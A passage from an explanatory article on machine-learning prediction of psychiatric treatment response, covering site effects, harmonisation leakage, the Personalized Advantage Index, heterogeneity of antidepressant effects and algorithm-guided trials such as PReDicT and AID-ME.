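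*Prediction of lithium response using genomic data* (Stone, Nunes and colleagues, 2021) pooled 2,210 patients from 14 centres, where response rates ranged from 11% in San Diego to 48% in Poznań. The combined rate was 36% at the five centres that followed patients over time and 24% at the nine that assessed them retrospectively or at a single point. The method of assessment may explain part of this gap, but the centres may also have treated different kinds of patients.

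### What happens when researchers hold out whole sites

Leave-one-site-out testing can expose these shortcuts. Researchers build a model on all the sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat until each site has been the test once. Several psychiatric studies have compared this, or a close variant, with a test that mixes the sites:

- Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, used brain scans from 30 cohorts to distinguish 2,288 people with depression from 3,077 healthy people. They held out groups of whole cohorts.
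- Nunes, Schnack and colleagues (2018), in *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders*, compared 853 people with bipolar disorder and 2,167 healthy people from 13 sites. Both this study and Belov's came from ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans.
- *Individualized prediction of three- and six-year outcomes of psychosis* used information that patients could report themselves to predict how 523 people with schizophrenia and related disorders would be doing years later.
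- *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* used scans from ten sites to identify depression.
- *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives* used scans from seven sites to identify ADHD.

The table gives balanced accuracy for the first and third studies and reported accuracy for the others.

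| Study | Sites mixed | Whole sites held out |
|---|---|---|
| Belov and colleagues, depression | 61–64% | 50–53% |
| Nunes and colleagues, bipolar disorder | 65% | 59% |
| *Individualized prediction*, psychosis outcomes | 62–68% | 60–65% |
| *Intelligent diagnosis*, depression | 68% | 66% |
| *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN*, ADHD | 75% | 75–77% |

Belov and colleagues did the most to find out why accuracy fell. Four of their cohorts contained no healthy people, whereas 75% of the largest cohort was healthy, so a scan's site was a strong clue to the diagnosis. When they kept equal numbers of patients and healthy people at each site, accuracy in the mixed test fell from 61% to 53%. Balancing age and sex across sites did not improve accuracy at held-out sites. A model could also identify the site much better than depression, and scanner type was the easiest to identify.

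The shortcut made results look particularly promising for patients taking antidepressants. Accuracy in distinguishing them from healthy people was 72% when the training and test data came from the same sites, but 56% when the test data came from sites left out of training. A reader who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the scans showed an effect of the drugs.

Nunes and colleagues' model kept some accuracy at new sites, but accuracy for single sites ranged from 45% to 81%. A team with access only to the best site could have published a much more impressive result. Because 72% of the participants were healthy, the AUC, which was 0.71 when sites were mixed, is easier to interpret than the accuracy.

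The ADHD model did no worse on held-out sites, which is good evidence that its accuracy did not depend on scanner differences. But reporting the best of many designs still inflates accuracy, even when sites are held out.

Most of these studies were about diagnosis. Researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately for such studies, so the proportions can easily differ a lot between sites. Everyone in a treatment-response study is a patient, so the shortcut may be weaker. The psychosis study is the closest to treatment response in the table, and its models lost only two or three percentage points.

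### Lithium and health records

Stone and colleagues tried to predict lithium response from 47,465 genetic variants. In the pooled data, their model had an AUC of 0.57 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.02 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Models trained on all centres but one did not meaningfully predict response at the remaining centre.

Even the AUC of 0.57 might partly reflect where patients lived, because genetic variants carry information about ancestry and response rates differed between countries. In San Diego, the model was 89% accurate only because it predicted that nobody would respond.

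Clinical information looked much more useful in *Prediction of Lithium Response using Clinical Data* (Nunes, Ardau and colleagues, 2020). A random forest using 180 clinical predictors from 1,266 patients at seven sites had a cross-validated AUC of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.46. The course of the illness and the absence of rapid cycling (frequent switches between episodes) were consistently informative, but the importance of many other features varied substantially between sites.

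That variation could mean that P(*y*|*x*) differs between sites, although noise in small samples would also produce it. The AUC of 0.80 comes from the pooled sample, so it may partly reflect the model distinguishing sites with high response rates from sites with low ones. Holding out each site in turn would show how much of the AUC depends on these site differences.

Health-record models have transferred better between sites. Hughes, Pradier and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability*, built a model on 25,524 patients at one New England medical centre and tested it on 26,176 patients at another. The AUC was 0.661 at the first centre and 0.663 at the second. For a simpler version, which condensed thousands of medical codes into ten topics, the AUC fell from 0.627 to 0.619.

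The two centres were similar in the ways that matter most for transferring a model between them. At both, 47% of patients reached a stable prescription with the first drug, and about a third never reached one at all. The large sample also protected the model from overfitting. A hospital in another country, with different billing codes and prescribing habits, would be a harder test.

However, Hughes and colleagues measured treatment stability, not symptom improvement. They counted a treatment as stable if the patient kept receiving the same prescription for at least 90 days, with few gaps. A patient who stayed on an ineffective drug because nobody reviewed it would count as a success. The model may therefore transfer well partly because it predicts how people use health care.

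### What ComBat removes

Researchers often try to remove site effects before building a model. The most common method, ComBat, originated in genetics, where laboratories process samples in batches that differ slightly. As *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* sets out, it describes each measurement as

*y*ᵢⱼᵥ = αᵥ + *X*ⱼβᵥ + γᵢᵥ + δᵢᵥεᵢⱼᵥ

Here *y* is a brain measurement, not the treatment outcome, and the subscripts *i*, *j* and *v* stand for site, person and measurement. The average is α, and *X*β covers characteristics the researchers want to preserve, such as age. The site adds a constant, γ, and multiplies the remaining variation, ε, by δ. ComBat estimates γ and δ for each site, then subtracts γ and divides by δ.

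For example, suppose the cortex averages 2.5 mm thick overall, but one scanner gives an average of 2.6 mm and spreads the values 1.5 times too widely. If we ignore other characteristics, ComBat would change a reading of 2.75 mm to 2.5 + (2.75 − 2.6)/1.5, or 2.6 mm.

Harmonisation can hide the site very well. In the preprint of the autoencoder study, a classifier used to identify the site scored 95% before harmonisation and 23% afterwards, on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity.

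But ComBat cannot separate the scanner's effect on a site's average from the effect of who was scanned there. If one site has mostly patients and another mostly healthy people, removing the difference between sites also removes much of the difference between the groups. *Increased power by harmonizing structural MRI site differences* describes a similar problem when a site with poor-quality scans also has older participants.

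To avoid this, researchers often include the outcome among the characteristics to preserve. They then need a test patient's outcome to harmonise that patient's scan, which is data leakage because the outcome would not exist yet in a real clinic.

Nieto and colleagues measured the consequences by predicting age from brain scans. The sites' participants came from different age ranges in one experiment and from the same age range in the other. The table shows the average error in years.

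| Method | Different ages at each site | Same ages at each site |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Harmonising everyone before splitting the data | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Using the test patients' real ages to harmonise them | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Harmonising without using age | 15.9 | 6.0 |

When ages differed between sites, the two leaky methods seemed to cut the prediction error by about two years. Harmonising without age removed so much of the signal that the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. When ages were balanced across sites, none of the methods made much difference.

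These results help explain why studies of leakage seem to disagree. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that correcting for site on the full dataset had almost no effect, whereas *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* found that harmonising before splitting the data inflated performance, especially when sites were small. The effect of this leakage probably depends on how strongly the outcome differs between sites, how many people each site has, and whether the harmonisation uses the outcome.

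Newer methods try to preserve the signal without leakage. Nieto and colleagues' method harmonises each test scan once for each possible outcome, as if that outcome were true, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. On simulated data with site effects but no real signal, it cut balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, so it removed most of the site effects' influence on predictions, but not all. *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead fills in the missing outcomes with several plausible values. The paper reports high accuracy without the usual inflation, in simulations and in brain scans from two studies of ageing.

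Belov and colleagues expected ComBat to improve accuracy on the depression scans, but it lowered the mixed-site result to about 52% and made no real difference at held-out sites. They could not rule out that ComBat had removed a weak real signal. However, the models were also close to chance at held-out sites without ComBat, so overcorrection can't be the main reason for the poor result. In their study of bipolar scans, Nunes and colleagues avoided statistical harmonisation because it can compromise the separation of training and test data and adds assumptions that are hard to check.

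A harmonised model also cannot make a prediction for a clinic's first patient until somebody has estimated the clinic's γ and δ from a batch of its own scans.

### Local retraining or one general model

Few clinics have enough data to build their own model, even where differences between sites give them a reason to. A local model can learn the clinic's own raters, services and patients, and it doesn't have to work anywhere else. But a clinic that starts 200 patients a year on an antidepressant, 40% of whom respond, gets only 80 responders a year. Under the old rule of ten events per candidate predictor, that is enough for eight predictors.

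Models also did poorly when tested at the site where they were built. Only two of the 14 lithium centres had a genetic model that beat chance on their own patients. In Belov's larger cohorts, single-site models were 50 to 55% accurate, and accuracy varied more across the smaller cohorts.

The best evidence for a general model comes from schizophrenia. In *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) argue that Chekroud's models failed because they had too many predictors for too few patients. They used 33 predictors and 4,634 patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials, while Chekroud used 217 predictors and 1,513 patients from five. Average balanced accuracy was 64%, compared with Chekroud's 54%, and it carried over to trials that weren't used to develop the model. It was 67% in another 1,463 patients from trials that compared active drugs.

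This result seriously challenges the idea that outcomes in schizophrenia depend too much on context for any model to transfer. It's unclear whether the extra patients or the shorter list of predictors helped more, because both changed at once, along with the algorithms. One company, Janssen, funded all the trials, so accuracy could still be lower in ordinary clinics. In the earlier example with a 40% response rate, a positive prediction from a model with 64% sensitivity and specificity would raise a patient's chance of responding from 40% to 54%.

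Richter and colleagues provide further support, though their model estimated the severity of depression rather than treatment response. At one hospital, research volunteers and ordinary inpatients differed in illness history, medication, personality and childhood neglect, but the model built on the volunteers still did very well on the inpatients. They also cite research on COVID-19 screening in which a ready-made model was already effective and adapting it to each site improved its predictions.

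A general model with limited local adjustment therefore seems the better starting point for most clinics. A few hundred local outcomes are enough to correct the base rate and check whether the predictions are too extreme. Re-estimating the weight of each predictor takes far more data. It is worth trying only if the recalibrated model still ranks local patients badly and a narrower mix of patients does not explain why. Even then, researchers can shrink the new weights towards those of the general model, so a few unusual patients do not change them much.

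## Comparisons of two treatments: can the data show who needs which one?

A model can rank patients correctly at every new clinic and still not help a clinician choose a treatment, because it may only identify people who do well on any treatment, even placebo, as the EMBARC results suggested. To choose between treatments A and B, a clinician needs to know how the same patient's outcome would differ between them. An ordinary trial shows each patient's outcome on only one of the two, and statisticians call the unobserved outcome the counterfactual.

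Giving each patient both treatments in turn only partly solves the problem. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, point out that symptoms fluctuate, so a patient who does better on a drug than on placebo may just have had a good month. Researchers would have to switch each patient between the two repeatedly to see whether the difference recurs. That is often impossible in depression, because antidepressants can take weeks to work and stopping them can cause prolonged withdrawal effects. Patients also can't unlearn what they learned in psychotherapy, so it is even harder to test this way.

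Randomised trials offer a way round this by assigning patients to A or B by chance. The two groups are then similar, so the outcomes on B show roughly what would have happened to the patients on A if they had been given B. This comparison works for groups, but it is hard to make the groups specific enough to guide one person's treatment.

### Why most of a model's accuracy can cancel out

A patient's predicted symptom score on each treatment has two parts:

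score on A = *p* + *a*

score on B = *p* + *b*

Here *p* is the patient's prognosis, which is the same under either treatment, and *a* and *b* are the parts that depend on the treatment. Lower scores are better, so the predicted advantage of B is *a* − *b*, and *p* cancels out however well the model predicts it. Prognostic markers affect only *p*, while predictive markers affect *a* − *b*. Researchers look for predictive markers by testing for an interaction, which means that the gap between the treatments differs between patients with and without the marker.

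A high AUC may therefore come almost entirely from *p*. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine With Software*, Kapelner, Bleich and colleagues (2021) note that initial severity is often the most important variable in response models, but the earlier research they cite had not found that it affects which treatment works better.

Most of the 19 studies in *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* did not formally separate prognostic from predictive features. Nine trained a separate model for each drug. Comparing two such models is risky because their errors combine. If each predicted probability has an independent random error of ten percentage points, the difference between them has an error of about 14 points. Only one study used a single model, AID-ME, to rank the treatments for each patient, and its developers estimated the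 benefit by simulation.

### How the Personalized Advantage Index works

*The Personalized Advantage Index* (DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) combined several predictive markers into one number for each patient. The data came from a trial that randomly assigned people with depression to the SSRI paroxetine or to cognitive behavioural therapy. A regression predicted each patient's final HAM-D score from the treatment, the patient's characteristics, and interactions between the two.

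The following scores are invented. They show the calculation for a patient with long-standing depression who lives alone and has already tried two antidepressants.

| | On the drug | In therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 10 | 10 |
| Long-standing depression | +3 | +3 |
| Two earlier antidepressants | +4 | 0 |
| Lives alone | 0 | +1 |
| Predicted final score | 17 | 14 |

The index is 17 − 14, or 3 points in favour of therapy. Long-standing depression worsens both predicted outcomes but doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the trial assigned this patient to the drug and the final score was 15. The drug prediction was then two points too high, but nobody can check the therapy prediction.

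DeRubeis and colleagues therefore tested the recommendations on groups. They compared the average final scores of patients who had by chance received the recommended treatment with those of patients who had not. They predicted each patient's scores with a regression fitted to all the other patients, a method called leave-one-out cross-validation.

The analysis covered 154 patients who had final scores, 104 on paroxetine and 50 in therapy. Those who had received the recommended treatment scored 1.78 points lower than those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standardised difference (*d*), which is the gap divided by the spread of scores, was 0.28. For 92 patients, the index was at least 3 points, the difference that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) counted as clinically significant. In this group the gap was 3.58 points (*d*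 = 0.58) and was statistically significant. DeRubeis and colleagues compared this favourably with the usual difference between an antidepressant and placebo.

However, they had taken their five predictive markers from earlier analyses of the same trial. The markers were marital status, employment, stressful life events, personality disorder and the number of earlier antidepressants. Leaving a patient out of the regression does not remove this data leakage.

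The predictions were also suspiciously large. The average index was 4.2 points, more than twice the gap observed in the whole sample. This is partly because the index always favours one treatment or the other, so its errors can't average out to zero. If two treatments worked equally well for everybody and the estimated difference had a random error of 5 points, the average index would still be about 4 points.

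### Later studies and a test in another trial

Other teams found similar benefits within single trials. *Predicting Optimal Outcomes in Cognitive Therapy or Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Depressed Individuals* (Huibers, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a Maastricht trial of cognitive therapy and interpersonal psychotherapy, which focuses on relationships. Among 134 patients, those who had received the recommended therapy did better (*d* = 0.51), but the researchers had searched about 60 variables for markers in the same patients. *Personalization of Treatment for Patients with Childhood-Abuse-Related Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reported a *d* of 0.55 among 149 patients, again from leave-one-out predictions within one trial.

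Other results have been weaker, even without a change of trial. *Individual Prediction of Optimal Treatment Allocation Between Electroconvulsive Therapy or Ketamine* reports no significant difference across about 470 patients, and a significant difference only among the 27% or fewer with the strongest recommendations.

The best test is in *Cross-trial prediction in psychotherapy* (2021), by van Bronswijk, Bruijniks and colleagues, including DeRubeis and Huibers. They built one index on the Maastricht trial, with 151 patients, and another on a second Dutch trial of similar therapies, with 200. Then they tested each index on the other trial's patients.

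| Index tested on | *d* | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The Maastricht trial it was built on | 0.57 | Yes |
| The second trial it was built on | 0.20 | No |
| The other trial, in each direction | 0.16 and 0.27 | No |

The Maastricht index lost at least half of its apparent benefit when it was applied to the other trial. Restricting the models to variables that both trials had recorded did not help. With 150 to 200 patients, the margin of error for *d* is about ±0.3, so the true benefit could be modest or zero. The two cross-trial results are also weaker evidence than two separate replications would be, because both depend on how well the same two trials agree.

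Even within the Maastricht trial, the advice depended on when researchers measured the outcome. In *Precision medicine for long-term depression outcomes using the Personalized Advantage Index approach*, Van Bronswijk, DeRubeis and colleagues (2021) built another index to predict depression over 17 months of follow-up. Its correlation with Huibers's index, which predicted scores soon after treatment, was only 0.33, and the two indices recommended different therapies for about a third of patients. The researchers suggest that short-term and long-term outcomes may call for different treatments, but noise in small samples would produce the same disagreement.

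### What a treatment rule is worth

The difference in outcomes between patients who did and did not get the recommended treatment overstates what a clinic would gain from using the rule. Even without the rule, a clinic that chose treatments by coin toss would give about half its patients the recommended one.

Kapelner and colleagues use trial data to estimate the gain from a treatment rule. They develop the rule on part of the data, then average the outcomes of the remaining patients whose actual treatment happened to match its recommendation. This average estimates the rule's value, which is the average outcome if everyone followed it. The gain is the difference between that value and the value of a simpler policy, such as random allocation. If lower scores are better, and matched patients average 10 points while an equal number of unmatched patients average 13, random allocation gives 11.5.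 The rule therefore gains 1.5 points, half the difference between the two groups.

They applied this to the same 154 patients as DeRubeis and colleagues. To avoid leakage, they chose six markers from published research instead of searching the trial data. The estimated gain over random allocation was 0.84 HAM-D points (confidence interval 0.44 to 2.66), well below NICE's three points. The gain corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.7 points between matched and unmatched patients, almost the same as DeRubeis's result for the full sample. The estimate may still be slightly too high, because four of the six markers were also among DeRubeis's five, so their selection may not have been fully independent of this trial.

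A stricter test is to compare a model's recommendations with giving every patient whichever treatment works better on average. Kapelner and colleagues say that, in their experience with other datasets, this policy is hard to beat. The long-term Maastricht results show why. Patients whose index favoured cognitive therapy did better on it, averaging 14.4 on the Beck Depression Inventory, a self-report questionnaire, compared with 19.8 for those who had interpersonal therapy. But patients whose index favoured interpersonal therapy did no better on it, averaging 14.7 compared with 13.7 on cognitive therapy. Following the index would therefore have given an average of about 14.5, compared with about 14.1 if everyone had received cognitive therapy.

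Kapelner and colleagues also simulated a trial in which the better treatment depended partly on a variable that was not measured. A perfect rule for choosing treatment would have gained 1.65 points, but the best rule of the kind they fitted gained only 0.79. The missing variable accounted for 85% of the shortfall and an oversimplified formula for the rest, so at least in this example, measuring that variable would have helped much more than improving the formula.

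### Why treatment selection needs large samples

Suppose a trial assigns half of its *N* patients to each treatment, and half of each group has some marker. If final scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference in average score between the treatments is 2σ/√*N*.

To test the marker, researchers estimate the treatment difference separately in patients with it and patients without it. Each estimate uses half the patients, so its standard error is √2 times as large. The interaction is the difference between the two estimates, and subtracting one from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again, to 4σ/√*N*, twice that of the average difference. Halving a standard error takes four times as many patients, so detecting an interaction as large as the average difference takes four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times.

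With a standard deviation of 8 points, researchers need about 220 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3 points. They need about 890 to detect an interaction of 3 points and about 3,570 to detect one of 1.5 points. If fewer than half the patients have the marker, detecting an interaction requires even more patients.

Neither interaction would even change the choice of treatment, because a drug that was better by 3 points on average would still be better in both groups. The other drug becomes the better choice for one group only if the interaction is more than twice the average difference. When two drugs are almost equal on average, a small interaction can reverse the choice, but it is just as hard to detect.

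Combining several markers may separate patients better than any one marker does. Luedtke and colleagues (2019) simulated rules that combine markers for depression in *Sample Size Requirements for Multivariate Models to Predict Between-Patient Differences*. They found that a study needs at least 300 patients per treatment for adequate power to detect a clinically significant gain from treatment selection. DeRubeis and colleagues had 50 patients in their smaller group, and both Dutch trials had fewer than 300 in total. Van Bronswijk's team acknowledged that their sample might be too small by this standard, but noted that the standard rests on a single simulation study.

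Larger samples should make real predictive markers easier to find. DeRubeis and colleagues expected the search to be most fruitful when treatments work in very different ways, as drugs and psychotherapy do. They thought the method would probably have limited power to choose between two drugs with similar mechanisms, as many antidepressant recommenders would have to do.

### Do patients differ in how much a drug helps them?

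All these methods assume that some patients benefit more from a drug than others. The fact that some patients recover on an antidepressant and others don't isn't enough to show this, because the same is true of patients on placebo. Those who recover on the drug may be the ones who would have recovered without it.

Several teams looked for evidence in the spread of outcomes. If a drug lowered every patient's score by exactly 2 points, scores on the drug would be as spread out as scores on placebo. If it lowered some patients' scores by 10 points and others' not at all, scores on the drug would usually be more spread out. The variability ratio is the standard deviation of outcomes on the drug divided by that on placebo.

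Munkholm and colleagues calculated this ratio from 222 antidepressant trials with 61,144 patients and found 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for changes in score. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, used 169 trials and also found 1.00, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.02. The two datasets overlap because both teams drew on the same collection of trials. Both concluded that the average effect, about 2 HAM-D points, is the best estimate for an individual patient.

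Another team had reached the opposite conclusion from the same collection by comparing coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Volkmann and colleagues showed that this method assumes the spread rises in proportion to the average improvement, whereas in these trials it barely rose. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* recommends the coefficient only for scales with a meaningful zero and equal ratios, which depression scales lack. It also warns that a difference in spread can have other causes, such as patients not taking the treatment.

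Equal spread doesn't prove that everyone benefits equally, though. The spread on the drug depends on a third quantity, the correlation between a patient's improvement on placebo and the extra benefit of the drug:

ratio² = 1 + *s*² + 2ρ*s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the drug's benefit divided by the standard deviation of outcomes on placebo, and ρ is the correlation. If ρ is negative, the last term can cancel the one before it. Volkmann and colleagues calculated how much the benefit could vary if the true ratio were 1.02. The last column of the table assumes that benefits follow a bell curve with an average of 2 points.

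| Correlation (ρ) | Largest standard deviation of benefit | Patients who gain more than 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 3.7 points | 9% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 points | 22% |
| −0.6 | 9.4 points | 30% |

Both teams consider a strong negative correlation unlikely. Munkholm and colleagues add that the spreads would be exactly equal only if the terms cancelled exactly. But if a drug mainly helps people who would not have recovered without it, the correlation should be negative.

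For example, suppose that out of 100 patients, 40 would improve by 15 points on placebo and 60 by only 5. The drug raises the improvement of 20 of those 60 to 15 points and does nothing for anyone else, so 60 patients now improve by 15 points and 40 by 5. The average benefit is 2 points and the spread is the same as on placebo, even though 20 patients gain 10 points each and the other 80 gain nothing. The correlation between improvement on placebo and benefit from the drug is about −0.4. The spreads would be nearly equal even with somewhat different numbers, because the spread changes by only about 2% as the share of patients with the larger improvement moves between 40% and 60%.

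*Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials* (Siegel, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the shapes of the distributions instead. It ranked the patients in each group by improvement and compared those at the same rank, such as the 25th percentile on the drug and on placebo. If the drug helped everyone equally, the gap would be the same at every rank. In one trial of the antidepressant venlafaxine and two trials of dasotraline for binge eating, the gaps varied significantly even though the spreads in the two groups were nearly equal. In three schizophrenia trials of antipsychotics, the gaps did not vary significantly.

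The binge-eating result is the most convincing because it recurred in a second trial. The venlafaxine result is weaker because its *p*-value was 0.034, uncorrected for testing 23 treatment groups. Siegel and colleagues, most of whom worked for a drug company, also judged significance against simulated bell curves, although some of the real distributions had two peaks. This mismatch can make chance differences look significant.

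They also argue for a negative correlation because trials with a larger placebo response tend to find a smaller benefit from the drug. Volkmann and colleagues had already cautioned against this kind of inference, because a pattern across trials can be absent or even reversed among the patients within those trials.

*Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response* reports a similar comparison of ranks in patients with severe depression, using individual records from 232 trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. Patients on the drug did at least as well as those on placebo at every rank, and the gap was largest in the middle. This is also evidence against the drug giving every patient the same benefit, at least on the percentage scale used. The scale may explain part of the pattern, because a patient who would recover fully on placebo could not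 improve further on a drug.

Antidepressants therefore probably help some patients more than others, but ranks cannot identify which patients those are. The patient at the 50th percentile on the drug is a different person from the patient at the 50th percentile on placebo, and nobody knows either patient's rank before treatment. Drug–placebo comparisons also don't show whether the people who benefit most from one antidepressant would have benefited just as much from another.

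DeRubeis and colleagues proposed a more direct test. Researchers would develop a rule in a randomised trial, then randomly assign new patients at the same clinic either to the treatment the rule recommends or to one chosen by chance. If the first group did better, that would show the rule was useful at that clinic, even though nobody had observed how any patient would have done on the other treatment.

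## Randomised trials of algorithm-guided antidepressant treatment

Three trials in depression have compared algorithm-guided care with usual care, rather than with randomly chosen treatment as DeRubeis and colleagues proposed. The comparison with usual care is closer to the decision a clinic faces, but anything else that comes with the algorithm, such as a longer conversation about side effects, can also affect the result.

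| | PReDicT (2021) | AID-ME (2025) | PETRUSHKA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to change treatment after one or two weeks | Which drug to start, and how to manage treatment | Which drug to start |
| Accuracy before the trial | 60% | AUC of 0.65 | AUC of 0.60 for stopping the drug |
| Patients | 913 | 74 | 540 |
| Comparison | Usual care | Guideline training and questionnaire results | Usual care |
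| Primary outcome | Response at week 8 | Remission at the end of the study | Stopping the drug by week 8 |
| Result, with and without the algorithm | 55.9% and 51.8% | 28.6% and 0% | 17% and 27% |
| Statistically significant | No | Yes | Yes |

### PReDicT: changing treatment after a week

*The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021) tested an algorithm that predicts after one week of treatment whether the patient will respond, so that the clinician can change the treatment early. It does not choose the first drug. Patients see a series of faces for half a second each and name the emotion. People with depression tend to see ambiguous faces as less happy than other people do, and antidepressants start to shift this bias well before most patients feel better. The algorithm combines the changes in a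 patient's answers and QIDS scores to give a yes-or-no prediction.

In earlier work, the algorithm's accuracy was 60%. That version was built on data from British patients who had all taken citalopram, so the researchers retrained it on the first 67 usual-care patients with eight-week results. Its accuracy in the trial was 57.5%.

The patients came from five European countries, mostly from primary care, and all were starting an SSRI. Everyone took the test before treatment and a week into it, but only clinicians in the guided arm saw the results. If the test predicted non-response, the researchers asked the clinician to consider a higher dose, a different drug or an additional one. Those patients repeated the test a week later.

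Response at week 8 was 55.9% in the guided arm and 51.8% in usual care. The odds ratio was 1.18 (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.56), so the true effect could plausibly range from about three percentage points worse to 11 points better. On the MADRS, response was slightly lower in the guided arm (57.6% versus 58.4%).

Two other results favoured the algorithm. Anxiety fell by 0.7 points more on a 21-point scale by week 8, and a score for everyday functioning improved by 2.2 points more by week 24. Browning and colleagues conclude that personalising treatment may improve outcomes, but this evidence is weak. They report 13 comparisons besides the primary one, and a strict correction for that many would require a *p*-value below about 0.004. The anxiety result (*p* = 0.04) is well above this threshold, and the functioning result (*p* = 0.004) is borderline. Patients rated both outcomes themselves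 and could work out which arm they were in. Only 58% of them provided a functioning score at week 24.

The difference in functioning was no longer significant by week 48. Browning and colleagues expected this, because the test should speed up recovery without making the drugs more effective. But faster recovery should also have shown up in the depression scores at week 8, and it didn't.

### How accuracy turns into patient benefit

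A prediction helps a patient only if it is right, the clinician acts on it, and the new treatment works better than the old one. We can use the PReDicT figures to estimate roughly how much benefit is lost at each step.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 520 would respond under usual care and 480 would not. A test that is right for 57.5% of each group would correctly flag 276 of the 480 non-responders and wrongly flag 221 of the 520 responders.

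Clinicians in the guided arm changed treatment within two weeks for 65% of the patients predicted not to respond. In usual care, clinicians never saw the predictions and changed treatment for 20% of such patients. The test therefore led to extra changes for only 45% of flagged patients, or 124 of the 276 true non-responders. If one in five of these changes produced a response, 25 more people in every 1,000 would respond.

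| Assumptions | Non-responders with an extra change | Extra responders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, clinicians always act, change works for 20% | 384 | 77 |
| Test is 57.5% accurate | 221 | 44 |
| Clinicians also act on only 65% of predictions | 124 | 25 |
| Change also works for only 10% | 124 | 12 |

The last row may best describe what happened. Most of the changes were dose increases, and Browning and colleagues cite doubts about whether higher doses of common antidepressants work better.

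None of these rows accounts for harm. About 99 of the 221 people flagged by mistake would also get an extra change they didn't need. If one in ten of those 99 lost their response because of it, the gain in the third row would fall from 25 to about 15.

Finding a more effective change in treatment can increase the benefit more than improving the test. In the third row's scenario, a perfect test would raise the gain from 25 to 43 responders. With the existing test, a change in treatment that worked twice as often would raise it to 50.

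Browning and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered the smallest worthwhile effect. To produce that difference with this accuracy and uptake, the extra changes would have had to work for about 81% of the non-responders who received them. Detecting a gain of 2.5 points would take about 12,500 patients. We would expect the trial's result whether the test was slightly useful or useless.

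Researchers could roughly halve the number of patients they need to recruit for such a trial by comparing only patients predicted not to respond, since the test should rarely affect anyone else's treatment. This is possible when both arms take the test, as they did in PReDicT.

### Was the test worth its cost?

Perić, Mayer and colleagues (2026) analysed the first 24 weeks of PReDicT in *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment*. The intervention cost €93 per patient. They found no significant difference between the arms in total costs or in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a measure of benefit that counts a year of life in poor health as less than a full year.

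If a health system is willing to pay €50,000 per QALY, the probability that the test is cost-effective is 53 to 59%, depending on which costs the analysis includes. For British patients, at the UK threshold of £30,000, the probability was 81 to 82% when the researchers counted only health and social care costs, and 71% when they added lost work and unpaid care. They did not analyse the other countries separately because the samples were too small, so it is hard to know whether the test offers better value in Britain than elsewhere.

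Patients in the guided arm also reported greater improvement on a broader measure of wellbeing, which the researchers collected only in Britain and Germany. But when they combined this measure with time, as they had for QALYs, the difference between the arms was not significant.

The largest change was a fall of about €2,600 per patient in total costs to society compared with the period before the trial. It occurred in both arms, whether or not clinicians saw the test results. Perić and colleagues suggest that regular monitoring, which everyone received, may itself be valuable. However, people often start treatment when they are at their worst, so some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway.

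### The AID-ME model and its simulated benefit

PReDicT tested early changes to treatment, whereas the AID-ME model helps to choose the first drug. *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* (Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, a neural network trained on data from 9,042 patients in antidepressant trials. It uses about 25 clinical and demographic variables to estimate a patient's chance of remission on each of eight drugs and two drug combinations.

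In internal validation on a random 10% of the patients, the AUC was 0.65 and the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated.

The researchers also estimated that remission would rise from 43% to 54% if every patient took the treatment with the highest predicted chance of remission. They calculated the 54% by taking each patient's highest prediction among the ten treatments and averaging those across patients. This average tends to be too high for the same reason that the best of 20 useless models looks good. If all ten treatments worked equally well and each prediction had an independent error of five percentage points, the highest prediction would still average about eight points above the true remission rate.

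Another of their estimates avoids this problem by using the real outcomes of patients who happened to receive their top-ranked treatment, and it was similar, at 55%. But the model most often ranked escitalopram first, and escitalopram also had the highest remission rate in the data. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that this drug is a main source of the predicted gain. Giving everyone escitalopram might therefore have worked nearly as well as following the model's recommendations.

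Some of escitalopram's apparent advantage may come from differences between the pooled trials rather than from the drug. The trials did not all compare the same treatments, so a drug could look better because the trials that included it had patients who were more likely to recover. Brain-scan models can make a similar error when they pick up differences between hospitals instead of signs of illness.

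### The AID-ME trial: 12 remissions against none

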